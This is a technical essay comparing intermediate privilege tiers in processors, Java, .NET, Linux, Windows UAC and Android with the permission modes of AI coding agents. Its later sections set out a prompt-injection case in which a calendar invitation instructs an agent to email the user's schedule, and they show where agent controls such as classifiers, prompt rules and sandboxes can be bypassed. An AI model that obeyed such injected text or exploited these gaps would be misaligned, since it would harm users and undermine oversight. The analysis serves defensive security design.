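Rings can express an access matrix only if, for any two rows, one includes all the permissions in the other. These rows do not meet that condition, because each side has something the other must not touch. As with any two subsystems in Multics, the side in the inner ring could read the other's data, and if both shared a ring, each could read the other's. Adding rings does not help, because the two sides would still either share a ring or have one in a ring inside the other's.

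The shortage gets worse as the number of resources grows. With *n* resources that a component may either use or not use, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of rights. A ranking can include at most *n* + 1 of them, since each level must add at least one resource to the level below. For a printer, a display and a network card, there are eight possible sets, and a ranking can include at most four. A driver usually needs only one device, but a ranking can include only one of the three single-device sets. If one level allows only the printer, any higher level that allows the display must also allow the printer.

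Schroeder and Saltzer knew about this limitation and thought it worth accepting. They wrote that making a general scheme of unranked domains cheap, simple and convenient was "a difficult research problem". Designers could understand nested levels well enough to convince themselves that the structure was complete. Schroeder and Saltzer also admitted that they had recognized rings as a restricted form of domains only in hindsight. They had first seen rings as a natural extension of the supervisor and user modes that many computers already had.

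Two hardware modes can, however, support unranked rights with help from software. Lampson describes an idealized system in which each component is a process with its own memory, and processes communicate only through messages. The system attaches the sender's identity to each message, so a process cannot pose as another. The process that receives a request decides where its own code starts, so a caller cannot jump past a check. In case no answer comes, a caller can arrange for a trusted process to send it a message after a set time. The system works even if the caller and the receiver do not trust each other.

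The kernel needs the privileged mode to keep the processes' memory separate and deliver their messages. Everything else can run in user mode. The firm's model and the board's program would then be two user-mode processes, and neither would have more privilege than the other. The model could still remember the figures that the board submits and reveal them later. Schroeder thought this very hard to prevent by technical means alone and suggested certifying programs and providing legal remedies.

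Processes explain much of Wilkes's verdict. A designer who wants to protect one component from another can run each in its own process, as Unix does with its shell, and choose that process's rights one by one, which is more precise than picking a ring. Lampson conceded that his message system was "in general rather inefficient", because each exchange has to go through the kernel. When speed mattered more than separation, as it did for NT's graphics, designers moved the component into the kernel, which, like using separate processes, did not require ring 1.

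Wilkes thought later attempts to build fine-grained protection into processors had also proved "a blind alley". A poor fit is therefore only part of the explanation, since designs that could express the traffic study exactly did not displace the two-mode processor.

### Testing the causes against each other

Portability alone does not explain which systems used the middle privilege levels. If it did, systems built for one processor family would use that family's middle levels, and systems that moved between families would not. OS/2 fits this pattern, but Windows 95 was built for one family and did not use its middle levels, and OpenVMS kept all four of its modes as it moved across four families.

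| System | Could it count on a middle level? | Could the hardware keep that level out of kernel memory? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS/2 on the 80286 | yes | yes, with segments | used ring 2 for device ports |
| Windows 95 and 98 | yes | only with segment limits | used two rings |
| Windows NT | no | on x86, only with segment limits | used two rings |
| Unix on the VAX | no, since it also ran elsewhere | yes | used two of four modes |
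| Xen on 32-bit x86 | yes | yes, with segment limits | ran guest kernels in ring 1 |
| Xen on 64-bit x86 | yes | no | moved guest kernels to ring 3 |
| OpenVMS on 64-bit x86 | yes | no | kept four modes in software |

OS/2 needed ring 2 because the 80286 could not give a program access to individual device ports. Windows 95 did not need ring 2 because it required at least an 80386, which could.

Xen gives the cleanest evidence about enforcement because the hardware changed while the program and its purpose stayed the same. Its developers stopped using ring 1 only when 64-bit mode removed the segment limits. They then used page tables to rebuild the intermediate level, as VMS Software later did for OpenVMS.

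A middle level is therefore harder to provide without hardware support, but still possible. Developers did the extra work when important code needed the level, and most operating systems had no such code. Portability was the main reason this didn't change, since programmers won't write software that depends on a level they can't count on. Few programmers missed having a middle level, because real components don't fit neatly into a ranking of privilege.

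### Intel's proposal to remove rings 1 and 2

Intel's *X86S ISA External Architectural Specification* (2023) describes X86S, a proposed simpler x86 without rings 1 and 2. Code could run only in ring 0 as 64-bit code, or in ring 3 as 64-bit or 32-bit code. Call gates would disappear, and the processor would treat all code and data segment limits as infinite.

The X86S proposal would also have removed the port permissions that had been an alternative to the middle rings. It fixed the I/O privilege level at 0 and made every port instruction fail in ring 3, regardless of the port map, which Letwin had expected to replace ring 2. A program that needed even one port would have had to go through the kernel.

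Intel cancelled X86S in December 2024. The cancellation is weak evidence of demand for rings 1 and 2, because the proposal would also have removed the 16-bit modes, 32-bit kernels and several other features that old software might need. FRED, another Intel redesign, changes how the processor enters and leaves the kernel and did not depend on X86S. Intel notes that FRED does not let a far call, the instruction that goes through a call gate, change rings. An operating system that turns FRED on therefore gives up the main route the 80286 provided between its four levels.

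### Four conditions for an intermediate tier

Reversing the causes that worked against the middle rings gives four conditions that a lasting tier must meet. These conditions come from a few related systems, so they need testing on other software and on agents. A tier that fails any condition but stays in wide use would count against the list, as would a tier that meets all four but falls out of use. Software may meet a condition that hardware does not, as in OpenVMS.

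An intermediate tier lasts if it meets these conditions:

1. It is available on every platform. The tier must exist, with the same meaning, wherever the software that relies on it runs. Data General's middle rings met the other conditions well enough for a database, and they still ended when the company changed its hardware. An agent's platforms are the operating systems, harnesses and hosted services on which people run it. To check the condition, try to turn the tier on in each of them and compare what it allows.

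2. It is enforced on every path. Ring 1 differs from ring 0 when code tries a privileged instruction but not when it reads a page, and the weaker check determines how much protection the ring gives. The standard to aim for is a reference monitor: a check on every access that the governed code cannot bypass or alter, and that is simple enough to verify. An agent can reach a file through a file tool, a shell command, a connector or a program that it writes and runs. To check the condition, attempt the same forbidden action by each route.

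3. It is cheap to operate. Schroeder and Saltzer wanted the cost of a protection to be so low that it would not influence anybody's choice of which protection to use. They counted complexity and inconvenience to users as part of that cost, along with storage and running time. For an agent, the cost includes delays, setup and the interruptions that a person has to deal with. To check the condition, observe whether people who start in the tier stay there or move to a broader one to get their work done.

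4. It matches something that needs exactly that authority. OS/2's ring 2 suited a routine that had to read a port, and VMS's executive mode suited its file services. To check the condition for an agent, write down the rights that a particular tool needs and compare them with the rights that the tier grants. A calendar connector and an email connector each need access that the other should not have, so no single rung on a ladder of permissions can fit them both.

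## Graded permissions in other software: which collapsed and which lasted

Programming languages, desktop systems and phones also have intermediate permission tiers, which do not rely on a processor's rings. Their designers had to let people run programs written by strangers, much like the calendar connector, without giving those programs control of the whole machine. These schemes test the four conditions outside hardware.

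### Java and .NET

Java began in 1996 with two levels of trust. A web browser could download small Java programs called applets, which a component called the Security Manager kept from accessing the user's files and network. Programs already on the machine could do anything. Java 1.1 let developers sign their applets, and a signed applet that the user trusted got the same access as a local program. An applet that needed to read a single file therefore had to be given full access.

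Java 1.2 added intermediate permissions. *JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021), a proposal to retire the Security Manager, explains that all code became untrusted by default, and users granted individual programs specific permissions, such as reading files in one directory. The permissions were not ranked, so a printer program and a display program could each get exactly what it needed.

Programs call other programs, however, and the Security Manager had to decide whose permissions counted. Suppose a payroll program calls a logging library, which tries to write to a log file. The Security Manager checks all the code that led up to the write. If *P*(*c*) is the set of permissions that code *c* holds, a chain of calls through *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ can use only the permissions they all share:

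*P*(*c*₁) ∩ *P*(*c*₂) ∩ … ∩ *P*(*c*ₙ)

If the library may write files but the payroll program calling it may not, the write fails. This stops untrusted code from using a trusted library's authority, much as the Multics effective ring stopped Bob from using Alice's. But for the write to succeed, the payroll developer must give the program a permission that only the library needs.

The library's author can avoid this by marking the write as privileged, which tells the Security Manager to ignore the permissions of the library's callers. Java's own libraries had to do this constantly. For example, a program with no permission to read files can still ask for the local time, but the time library has to read a time-zone database to answer, so it must mark that read as privileged. *JEP 486*, the proposal that disabled the Security Manager, counts over 1,200 methods that had to raise their privileges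 and over 1,000 that had to check permissions.

Application developers also found the Security Manager hard to use. A developer who only wanted to restrict which files a program could read had to find and grant every other permission it used, because there was no way to grant everything except certain permissions. Mullan writes that it was often easiest to grant a permission called AllPermission. Checking was also slow, so Java left the Security Manager off by default for programs started from the command line. According to Mullan and Buckley, few applications ever turned it on, and most of those granted all permissions to their code. For those applications, the middle tier was the same as full access.

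The maintainers based that last claim on experience, not a count, and they had an interest in dropping a feature that took up much of their time. Later events support their claim, though. Java 17 began warning users of the Security Manager in 2021, and Mullan and Buckley saw hardly any discussion of the warnings. The web server Tomcat, one of the few projects that had shipped a ready-made policy, dropped its support. Some people objected, including Firmstone, who defended the Security Manager on grounds of least privilege in *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*. Java 24 disabled it in March 2025, and Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* confirms that a later release will remove what remains.

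The Security Manager failed mainly because it took too much work to operate. Portability wasn't the problem, since it was available wherever Java ran. It had also lost applets, the code it suited best, when Oracle removed their browser plugin in 2018. By then the main threat had changed from hostile programs to hostile data, and Mullan says the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on a 2020 industry list.

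Mullan and Buckley recommend running the whole Java program in a container or another operating-system sandbox. This is easier to set up, but the boundary then surrounds the whole program, so a plugin running inside it gets the same access as the program itself.

Microsoft's .NET Framework had a similar scheme called Code Access Security. It assigned permissions to code based on factors such as where the code came from, and code with less than full permissions ran in "partial trust". Microsoft stopped applying the machine-wide policy by default in 2010, later warned developers not to rely on the scheme as a security boundary, and left it out of the newer versions of .NET. The warning suggests that enforcement was the weak point. But Code Access Security, like Java's scheme, checked the whole chain of callers, so the two cases are not fully independent evidence.

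### One Linux capability that absorbed much of root's power

On a Unix system, the root account can do anything. Linux divides root's power into pieces called capabilities, which a program can hold separately. For example, CAP_SYS_TIME lets a program set the system clock, and CAP_KILL lets it send signals to any process, including the signal to stop. Like Java's permissions, capabilities are not ranked. An attacker who takes over a program that holds only CAP_SYS_TIME can change the clock but doesn't automatically become root.

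Linux 3.2 had 36 capabilities, but the kernel's developers relied heavily on one of them, CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Kerrisk (2012), in *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, searched the kernel's source code and found 1,167 uses of capabilities, of which 451 (39%) were CAP_SYS_ADMIN. When he left out device drivers and code for rarer processors, in case they were inflating the share, it was still 30% (167 of 552). The same narrower count gave 16% (23 of 147) for Linux 2.2, which introduced capabilities. In a 2019 update, posted in LWN's *Comments on "CAP_SYS_ADMIN"*, Kerrisk reported that the share in Linux 5.2 was just over 45% on the full count.

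In Kerrisk's explanation, a developer has written a new feature that needs protection and must choose a capability for it. The list of capabilities is long, the comments describing them are out of date, and nobody is in charge of assigning them. The developer knows only that system administrators will use the feature, so they pick a capability with "admin" in its name. Each such choice is reasonable, but together they broaden that capability until it covers a bit of everything.

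Some developers defended putting new features under CAP_SYS_ADMIN. One who had added privileged features to the kernel wrote in the comments that they always looked through the existing capabilities and almost never found a better fit. Another pointed out that putting a new feature under a narrow capability silently gives new power to every program that already holds that capability. CAP_SYS_ADMIN is therefore the cautious choice for whoever adds a feature, even though it is bad for programs that need only a small part of it.

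A program with CAP_SYS_ADMIN is close to root in practice. Kerrisk notes that a hostile process can use it in several ways to gain all the other capabilities. For example, CAP_SYS_ADMIN includes the right to mount file systems. Serge Hallyn, who maintains the kernel's capabilities code, explained in the comments that a process could use this right to cover trusted system directories with its own files. Kerrisk adds that many narrower capabilities can also lead to full root access. Splitting a capability therefore helps only if each piece is harmless on its own.

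The kernel's developers have split a few parts off CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Linux 5.8, for example, added CAP_PERFMON to separate performance monitoring from the "overloaded" CAP_SYS_ADMIN, according to Linux man-pages' *capabilities*. But Kerrisk expected the kernel to keep accepting the old capability wherever it added a new one, because existing programs would otherwise break. New capabilities can therefore let new programs run without CAP_SYS_ADMIN, but they don't make it less powerful.

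These counts measure how often the kernel's code checks for CAP_SYS_ADMIN, not what share of privileged programs hold it. Linux's loose organization, which Kerrisk suspects is to blame, may not be the cause, because one commenter saw much the same thing in VMS in the 1980s. VMS had a list of separate privileges as well as its four modes and, presumably, a central team to manage them.

Every Linux system has capabilities, and the kernel enforces them, but for many features they don't match what a program needs very well. They remain in use for programs with narrow needs and as a guard against accidents. The commenter who defended CAP_SYS_ADMIN as a category for miscellaneous features also used capabilities to stop a process from changing other people's files by mistake. The process could have gained that power deliberately, but it wouldn't do so through an ordinary bug.

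### Windows User Account Control

Windows has long had a tier below administrator, the standard user, who cannot install most software or change system settings. Few people at home used it. *User Account Control*, a 2008 post by Fathi, the Microsoft vice president responsible for the core of Windows, reports that 75% of machines had a single account with full administrator rights, excluding those in companies and in families using parental controls. Software developers therefore assumed that their programs would have those rights, and many programs failed without them.

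User Account Control (UAC) arrived with Windows Vista in 2007 and added a tier between standard users and administrators. When an administrator signs in, Windows creates two tokens, which are records of what a program may do. Ordinary programs run with a standard user's token. If a program needs more access, Windows dims the screen and shows a prompt that other programs cannot imitate or click. If the user approves, the program gets the full administrator token. A standard user sees a similar prompt but has to enter an administrator's password.

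Home administrators accepted 89% of prompts in Vista and 91% after its first major update, according to Microsoft's usage data. Many of those programs were presumably legitimate, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But in a laboratory study that Fathi describes, only 13% of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. When Microsoft then tested clearer designs, 83% could explain the prompt. Fathi does not say how many people took part in either test.

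Users saw the prompts often enough that answering them became a habit. In Vista's first months, users saw at least one prompt in half of their sessions (a session lasted from sign-in to sign-out, or 24 hours). Windows itself caused about 40% of the prompts. A user who downloaded a program with Internet Explorer often had to get past the browser's warning and then a UAC prompt for the same program.

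UAC had a larger effect on software developers. The number of different programs and tasks that caused prompts fell from 775,312 in the early months to 168,149 in August 2008, a drop of 78%. Some of the fall may reflect people installing less software as their computers aged, but Fathi attributes it to developers rewriting programs that had never needed administrator rights. Microsoft's 2009 article *User Account Control* says the prompts were mainly for convenience rather than security. If people had needed to switch to an administrator account for administrative work, most would have switched once and stayed in it, and developers would have had no reason to change their programs.

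The ordinary token is useful even if nobody reads the prompts. An administrator can set Windows 7 to approve every request silently, and programs that don't request full rights still run without them. Microsoft's *User Account Control in Windows 7 Best Practices* warns that turning UAC off also disables features such as Internet Explorer's Protected Mode.

Protected Mode relied on integrity levels, which Vista also introduced. Windows labels processes and files as low, medium, high or system, and by default a process cannot change anything with a higher label than its own. In Protected Mode, Internet Explorer ran at low, so a hostile web page that took over the browser could not easily alter the user's documents, which were at medium. The browser was an obvious program to put in this middle tier, and the tier required no prompts. But users who switched off UAC to stop prompts unrelated to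 the browser lost this protection too.

A UAC approval also covers far more than the action that prompted it. A program that needs to change one system setting gets full administrator rights for as long as it runs. The elevated program also shares files and settings with the user's other programs, which gives malware a chance to tamper with it. Microsoft designed a successor, administrator protection, to prevent this sharing. According to Microsoft's *Administrator protection*, Windows runs each approved program under a hidden, separate account and destroys its administrator token when the program ends.

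Better enforcement of the separation made the tier harder to use and unsuitable for some computers. Approved programs lose access to the user's network drives, saved sign-ins and settings, and Microsoft advises against the feature on computers that need Hyper-V or the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which run other operating systems inside Windows. Microsoft included the feature in an October 2025 update and then withdrew it. It had returned, off by default, by the time of Microsoft's release notes *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026). Microsoft says in the notes that the feature is not a formal security boundary, although it had earlier called it one.

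### Android permissions

Android gives each app its own Linux user ID, so by default an app cannot read another app's private files. To do more, an app needs permissions, which come in three main classes. Android automatically grants normal permissions, which carry little risk. Dangerous permissions, such as access to contacts or the microphone, need the user's approval. Signature permissions go only to apps signed with the same key as the software that defined the permission, which reserves many powerful functions for the phone's own software.

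Early versions of Android showed users a list of the permissions an app wanted when they installed it, and users could accept the whole list or cancel. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions, and about 90% of apps asked for at least one that triggered a warning. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether people noticed and understood the lists. They surveyed 308 Android users through advertisements in apps and observed another 25 in person.

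In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. People may exaggerate their caution, so the researchers also asked the participants they met in person to install a coupon app on their own phones and talk through what they were doing. The researchers did not mention permissions or reveal that they studied security. Of the 24 people they could assess, four looked at the permissions list, ten didn't look but knew about it, and ten didn't know it existed. Three of those who knew about the list said they used to read such lists but had stopped.

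Comprehension was also poor. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and an answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. By this strict standard, only 8 of 302 people got all three right and the average score was 21%, though 53% of answers included at least one correct option. Even for the permission to read calendar events, one of the easiest, only 46 of 101 answers were fully correct. About 11% of respondents thought it also let an app add events.

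Felt and colleagues concluded that the system was neither a total success nor a complete failure. A fifth of the participants they met in person could describe a time when they had canceled an installation because of permissions. A fifth also knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well, and the researchers suggested that these people could protect other users if those users saw their opinions in reviews. In the coupon task, 22 of the 25 participants read reviews before installing.

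Since Android 6.0, released in 2015, apps have had to request dangerous permissions while running. Users can refuse a permission and still use the app, or revoke it later. Android 10 let people share their location only while using an app. Android 11 added single-use permissions and began revoking permissions from apps unused for months. Android also stopped asking users about low-risk permissions such as internet access. The 2012 results describe the old installation lists, so they don't show how carefully people read the newer prompts.

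Android's middle tier already largely worked when only one user in six paid attention, because much of the protection doesn't depend on the user. If a developer doesn't request permission to send text messages, the app can't send them, whether or not anybody reads the list of permissions it requests. Even a user who approves everything grants only what is on that list, and none of the permissions reserved for the phone's own software. In UAC, by contrast, a careless approval gives a program full administrator rights.

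Enforcement had gaps. After writing a question about the camera permission, Felt and colleagues discovered that any app could view or edit the photo library without asking for permission. Permissions also don't exactly match what apps need, because Android groups related permissions to reduce the number of prompts. An app that the user has allowed to read the calendar can usually get permission to edit it without asking again.

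### Comparing the schemes

In these cases, how much an approval or grant covered mattered more than portability, the main obstacle for the middle rings. Portability decided none of them, probably because each scheme's owner controlled the platform it ran on. Users of both UAC and early Android often failed to understand what they were approving, but Android's tier held up better because each approval covered less. In Java, precise permissions were not enough, because developers had to work out the set themselves and could skip that work by granting everything. Android developers also have to list permissions, but they cannot grant themselves all of them.

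Linux capabilities and UAC are evidence against using the four conditions to predict which tiers last, since each falls well short on at least one condition but has been in use for almost two decades or more. The conditions better predict whether a tier limits a hostile program. A tier that doesn't may still survive if it prevents accidents or, like UAC, pushes developers to request fewer privileges.

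These five schemes are well-known cases with good records, not a random sample, so they cannot show what share of intermediate tiers collapse. Anyone who applies the conditions to them already knows the outcome, which makes it easy to pick a condition that fits. The schemes do show that an intermediate tier can last on a very large scale with inattentive users, and that a more precise scheme can fail. The effective tiers in the table are a judgement about typical use and would differ for some users.

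| Scheme | Declared tiers | Effective tiers | Deciding condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java Security Manager | sandbox, chosen permissions, all permissions | sandbox and full access in the applet era; only full access since Java 24 | cheap to operate: failed |
| .NET Code Access Security | several grades of partial trust, full trust | only full trust in current .NET | enforced on every path: probably failed |
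| Linux capabilities | ordinary user, separate capabilities, root | three for programs with narrow needs; two for those that need CAP_SYS_ADMIN | matched to a need: failed for many features |
| Windows UAC | standard user, administrator with prompts, full administrator | close to two for programs that ask a home administrator for full rights | matched to a need: failed, since approval grants everything |
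| Android permissions | normal, dangerous, signature | three | matched to a need: largely held |

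## The permission tiers AI agents offer and where they are enforced

Coding agents edit files and run commands on a programmer's machine, and their makers describe in detail what each permission tier allows. Three widely used agents are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Some of their tiers determine when the agent must stop and ask a person. Others limit what the agent's commands can access, which is closer to what a processor's rings do.

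The table is based on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, and Google's *Core concepts* and *Policy engine*. The first two Codex entries apply when Codex can ask the user for more access, and the last applies when approvals are off.

| Product | Tier | What runs without asking the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Manual | reads |
| | Accept edits | reads, and file edits and common file commands in the working directory |
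| | Plan | reads, and usually commands that a reviewing model approves |
| | Auto | reads, most edits in the working directory, and other actions that a reviewing model approves |
| | Don't ask | reads and actions approved in advance; it refuses the rest |
| | Bypass | nearly everything |
| Codex | Read-only | reads |
| | Workspace-write | reads, and edits and commands within the project folder, with no network access |
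| | Danger-full-access | everything |
| Gemini CLI | Plan | reads |
| | Default | reads and other low-impact actions |
| | Auto-edit | the same, plus file edits |
| | YOLO ("you only look once") | everything |

### Claude Code's modes and rules

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. By default it blocks actions such as deploying to production, deleting cloud storage in bulk or sending sensitive data to outside services. Sessions started in Manual mode before version 2.1.228, then in auto mode on some plans. Since version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions have started in auto mode on every plan. Sessions still start in Manual mode if the model doesn't support auto mode or the organization uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

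Users can add rules for particular tools and commands. An allow rule approves a command in advance, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the command in every mode, including bypass. An allow rule can cover a single command, such as the one that runs a project's tests.

Claude Code suspends very broad allow rules when a session enters auto mode and restores them when it leaves. A rule that approved every shell command, for example, would let those commands skip the classifier, and auto mode would then allow almost any command that bypass mode does.

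Bypass mode keeps a few limits. For example, it still prompts the user before running a command that it recognizes as deleting their whole home directory. In version 2.1.311, Anthropic in effect added a tier above bypass mode, previously the highest, by letting users turn off that prompt too. They do this by setting a variable whose name includes EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS.

### Codex's sandbox and a tier that OpenAI removed

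Codex has a sandbox mode, which limits what the agent's commands can do, and a separate approval policy, which determines when Codex prompts the user for approval. Suppose an agent in the workspace-write sandbox is fixing a bug. It can edit the code and run the tests without a prompt because both stay inside the project folder. It then needs to download a library, but network access is off by default. Codex prompts the user to approve the command if the policy is "on-request". If the policy is "never", there is no prompt, and the agent has to work without the library.

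The operating system enforces the sandbox, so the limits also apply to programs that a command starts. On macOS, Codex uses Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandbox. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap and seccomp, which restrict what a program can access and which system calls it can make. Even within the project folder, the sandbox makes some directories read-only, including those that hold the version history and Codex's settings.

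Codex used to have another approval policy, called "untrusted". Under it, Codex automatically ran only known-safe read operations and asked before any command that could change something, even if the sandbox would have contained the effects. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that OpenAI removed this policy in version 0.149.0 on August 20, 2026, and that a session requesting it now stops with an error. Vaughan suggests using the on-request policy instead and adding rules for individual commands that should always prompt, such as those that publish code.

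OpenAI dropped a tier that depended on frequent prompts and kept the ones that depend on the sandbox. Vaughan doesn't report OpenAI's reasons, so this is only weak evidence that people disliked the prompts. The sandboxed tiers seem usable for daily work, since OpenAI limits its own use of Codex to the read-only and workspace-write modes. It allows network access to expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

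### How Gemini CLI combines rules

Gemini CLI's modes work by switching rules on and off. Each rule covers certain tools and can apply in every mode or only in some. If rules conflict, the policy engine compares a number that it computes from each rule's source and priority:

rank = source level + priority / 1000

The source level is 1 for built-in rules, 2 for the project's, 3 for the user's and 4 for an administrator's. An administrator's rule with a priority of 20 gets a rank of 4.020, so it overrides a user's rule with a priority of 100, which gets 3.100. A company's restrictions therefore hold even if an employee writes a conflicting rule.

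Plan mode depends on these rules too. Google doesn't carry approvals from other modes into plan mode, so it stays read-only by default. But users can change its rules, and any rule that doesn't name a mode applies there too. A user who writes a general rule to allow a tool may therefore allow it in plan mode without realizing it.

### One name, several meanings

All three products have tiers between asking about everything and asking about nothing, but the same name can mean different things. In Codex, "Auto" means that the agent works in the workspace-write sandbox, which the operating system enforces, and a person answers its requests to go beyond it. In Claude Code, it means that a classifier model reviews the agent's actions. Qwen Code, another coding agent, also uses a classifier, according to *Approval Mode* in its documentation. LangChain, which makes software for building agents,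 calls its Auto mode an "authorization heuristic" and offers it only in sessions without a sandbox. If a company told its staff to use Auto mode, the kind of protection they got would depend on which product they used.

The term "default" is also unclear. Gemini CLI's Default mode asks before editing a file, while the recommended setting for a version-controlled project in Codex lets Codex edit files without asking. In Claude Code's settings, the value "default" selects Manual mode, but most sessions no longer start in that mode by default.

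Even a read-only tier can mean different things within one product. In Claude Code's plan mode, what happens to a shell command depends on the session:

- If auto mode is available, the classifier usually reviews the command.
- If it isn't, the user has to approve any command that Claude Code doesn't recognize as read-only.
- If the user started an interactive terminal session with bypass mode available, neither check applies.

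In such a terminal session, Claude Code still instructs the model not to edit files, but any edit the model attempts goes through. Although the user sees two modes, plan and bypass are then effectively one tier, because the harness allows the same actions in both and only the instruction to the model differs.

Sandbox support also depends on the operating system. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands runs on macOS, Linux and version 2 of the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL). Codex has a native Windows sandbox, but it stopped supporting version 1 of WSL when it changed its Linux sandbox. The Linux sandbox may not work inside a container, in which case OpenAI advises relying on the container for isolation and running Codex with full access inside it.

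Agent tiers therefore fail the first condition when compared across products, because they are not available on every platform with the same meaning. This may matter little to a programmer who uses one agent on one machine. It is a bigger problem for the author of a calendar connector, who wants it to work in many harnesses and cannot tell users which tier to choose in each.

### Labels that tools give themselves

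Connectors could avoid this problem if they labeled what each tool does and every harness used those labels to assign tools to tiers. The Model Context Protocol defines such labels, including read-only and destructive, but a harness cannot rely on labels from a server it doesn't trust, because a malicious connector could label a tool as read-only even though it deletes events.

Codex uses the labels mainly to add caution. If a tool has the destructive label, Codex always asks for approval, even if the tool also has the read-only label. Falsely labeling a connector's tools as destructive brings no advantage, because it only leads to more prompts. Claude Code similarly asks the user when a connector marks a tool as needing a person's involvement, even if an allow rule covers the tool. In don't-ask mode, it refuses the call.

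Side effects are harder to control when a tool's label omits them. According to OpenAI, Codex can ask for approval when a connector tool advertises side effects, but this does not help when the tool has side effects it does not declare. A harness can safely use a tool's own label to restrict it, but someone other than the tool's author has to decide whether to give it more access.

### Ranked messages

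Harnesses also rank the text they send to a model. Each message has a role, such as system for the product's standing rules, developer for an application's instructions, user for the person's request and tool for a tool's result. Model developers train some models to follow the higher-ranking message when two conflict, an approach called the instruction hierarchy. Suppose the system message forbids sending email without confirmation, and the title of a calendar invitation contains an instruction to email the user's schedule to a stranger. The title reaches the model in a lower-ranking tool message, so the model should ignore the instruction.

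These roles resemble processor rings but are enforced differently. A processor compares ring numbers before each access and refuses any that breaks the rules. A model reads all the messages together and has only learned to prefer some over others. Li, Huang and colleagues' October study, *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), therefore gives the instruction hierarchy partial credit for being hard to bypass and none for resisting tampering or being verifiable. The study bases this assessment on where the rule is enforced and did not measure how often models confuse the ranks. Better training could make such confusion rarer, but the protection would still depend on how the model behaves.

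The ranks may also be lost when a harness switches models. If the harness uses four roles and the new model's input format has only two, one for the user and one for the model's replies, then the system rules, the developer's instructions and the tool results all have to go into user messages, and the format no longer distinguishes the four ranks. The harness can put a heading above each, but a heading is ordinary text with no special authority. NT's designers faced a similar problem with processors that had no ring 1.

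Another approach ranks the parties involved instead of their messages. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, use the order person, organization running the agent, main agent, sub-agents (helpers that the main agent starts) and tools. In a well-designed system, nobody passes on more authority than they hold. If *S*₀ is the set of actions the person may authorize and *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on are the sets that the later parties receive, then:

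*S*₀ ⊇ *S*₁ ⊇ *S*₂ ⊇ …

Surapani and colleagues also want the harness to track where content came from, because an inbox is both a tool that the agent needs permission to use and a source of strangers' text. The harness would check both the agent's permissions and the content's origin at every tool call. In the invitation example, the agent might have permission to send email, but the harness could refuse this particular message because a stranger's text had prompted it. The proposal draws on a review of 89 sources, and others would still have to build and test it.

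### The reference-monitor criteria

James Anderson set out the three criteria for a reference monitor in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. They also apply to rules for agents, such as a rule that an agent may not write outside the project folder. The agent's maker could put that rule in the prompt, in the code of the file-editing tool or in an operating-system sandbox.

| Where the rule is | Does it check every access? | Is it safe from tampering? | Can people verify it? |
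|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | no | no | no |
| In one tool's code | only those made through that tool | only if the agent cannot change the tool or its settings | often, for that tool |
| In an operating-system sandbox | yes, for the programs inside it | yes | yes |

The ratings for prompts and sandboxes come from Li and colleagues, and the middle row follows from their argument that an external check protects only the routes it covers. A rule in the prompt fails every test. The model may not follow it, the rule arrives in the same input as the text it is supposed to control, and people cannot inspect the neural network well enough to confirm in advance that the rule will work.

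Anthropic makes a similar distinction between instructions and rules in its guidance to users. If a user tells Claude Code not to publish any code, the classifier treats that as a reason to block later attempts. But the classifier rereads the instruction in the conversation each time, because Claude Code does not store it as a rule. The instruction can therefore be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for users who need a guarantee.

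Li and colleagues call a sandbox verifiable in the sense that people can check its policy in advance, but the code that applies the policy can still contain errors. Vaughan reports that until version 0.150.0, Codex's sandboxes on Linux and Windows allowed access to some files when they could not determine whether the policy covered them. The macOS version already blocked access in such cases. OpenAI could fix this in the sandbox itself, whereas a prompt rule has no equivalent component to fix.

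Coding agents protect their own settings from tampering because an agent that could edit the file listing its permissions could promote itself to a higher tier. Claude Code and Codex both have special rules for their own configuration files. In Claude Code, an allow rule in the settings cannot approve changes to these files in advance, although bypass mode lets the changes through.

### What *Ring-0 by Default* found

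Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from standard operating-systems textbooks and looked for the equivalent of each in AI agents. They used product documentation, source code and earlier research. Each mechanism got a verdict:

- **Equivalent:** 11 mechanisms work in essentially the same way in agents.
- **Degraded:** 26 exist, but their protection depends on the model or on an incomplete check.
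- **Changed:** 14 exist but behave differently. For example, resuming a session restores its text but not the full state of the work.
- **Missing:** 65 have no counterpart that the researchers could find.

Most of the missing mechanisms are protections, such as privilege levels, resource limits, and records that the agent cannot alter. Only four of the 11 equivalent mechanisms are protections, and all four, including sandboxing, work at the boundary between the agent and the computer.

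The counts are rough because 84 of the 116 verdicts rest on the researchers' own analysis of designs and documentation. The textbook's list also gives minor mechanisms the same weight as major ones, so the share marked missing (65 of 116, or 56%) doesn't measure how much security agents have lost.

The researchers tested 25 of the mechanisms in thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They ran each product in a fresh container without internet access and used the same OpenAI model in all three, so that differences in the results would come from the harness. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued tool calls directly, which showed what the harness would block regardless of the model's choices. In others, the model chose the tool calls, and the researchers repeated each of these tests five times.

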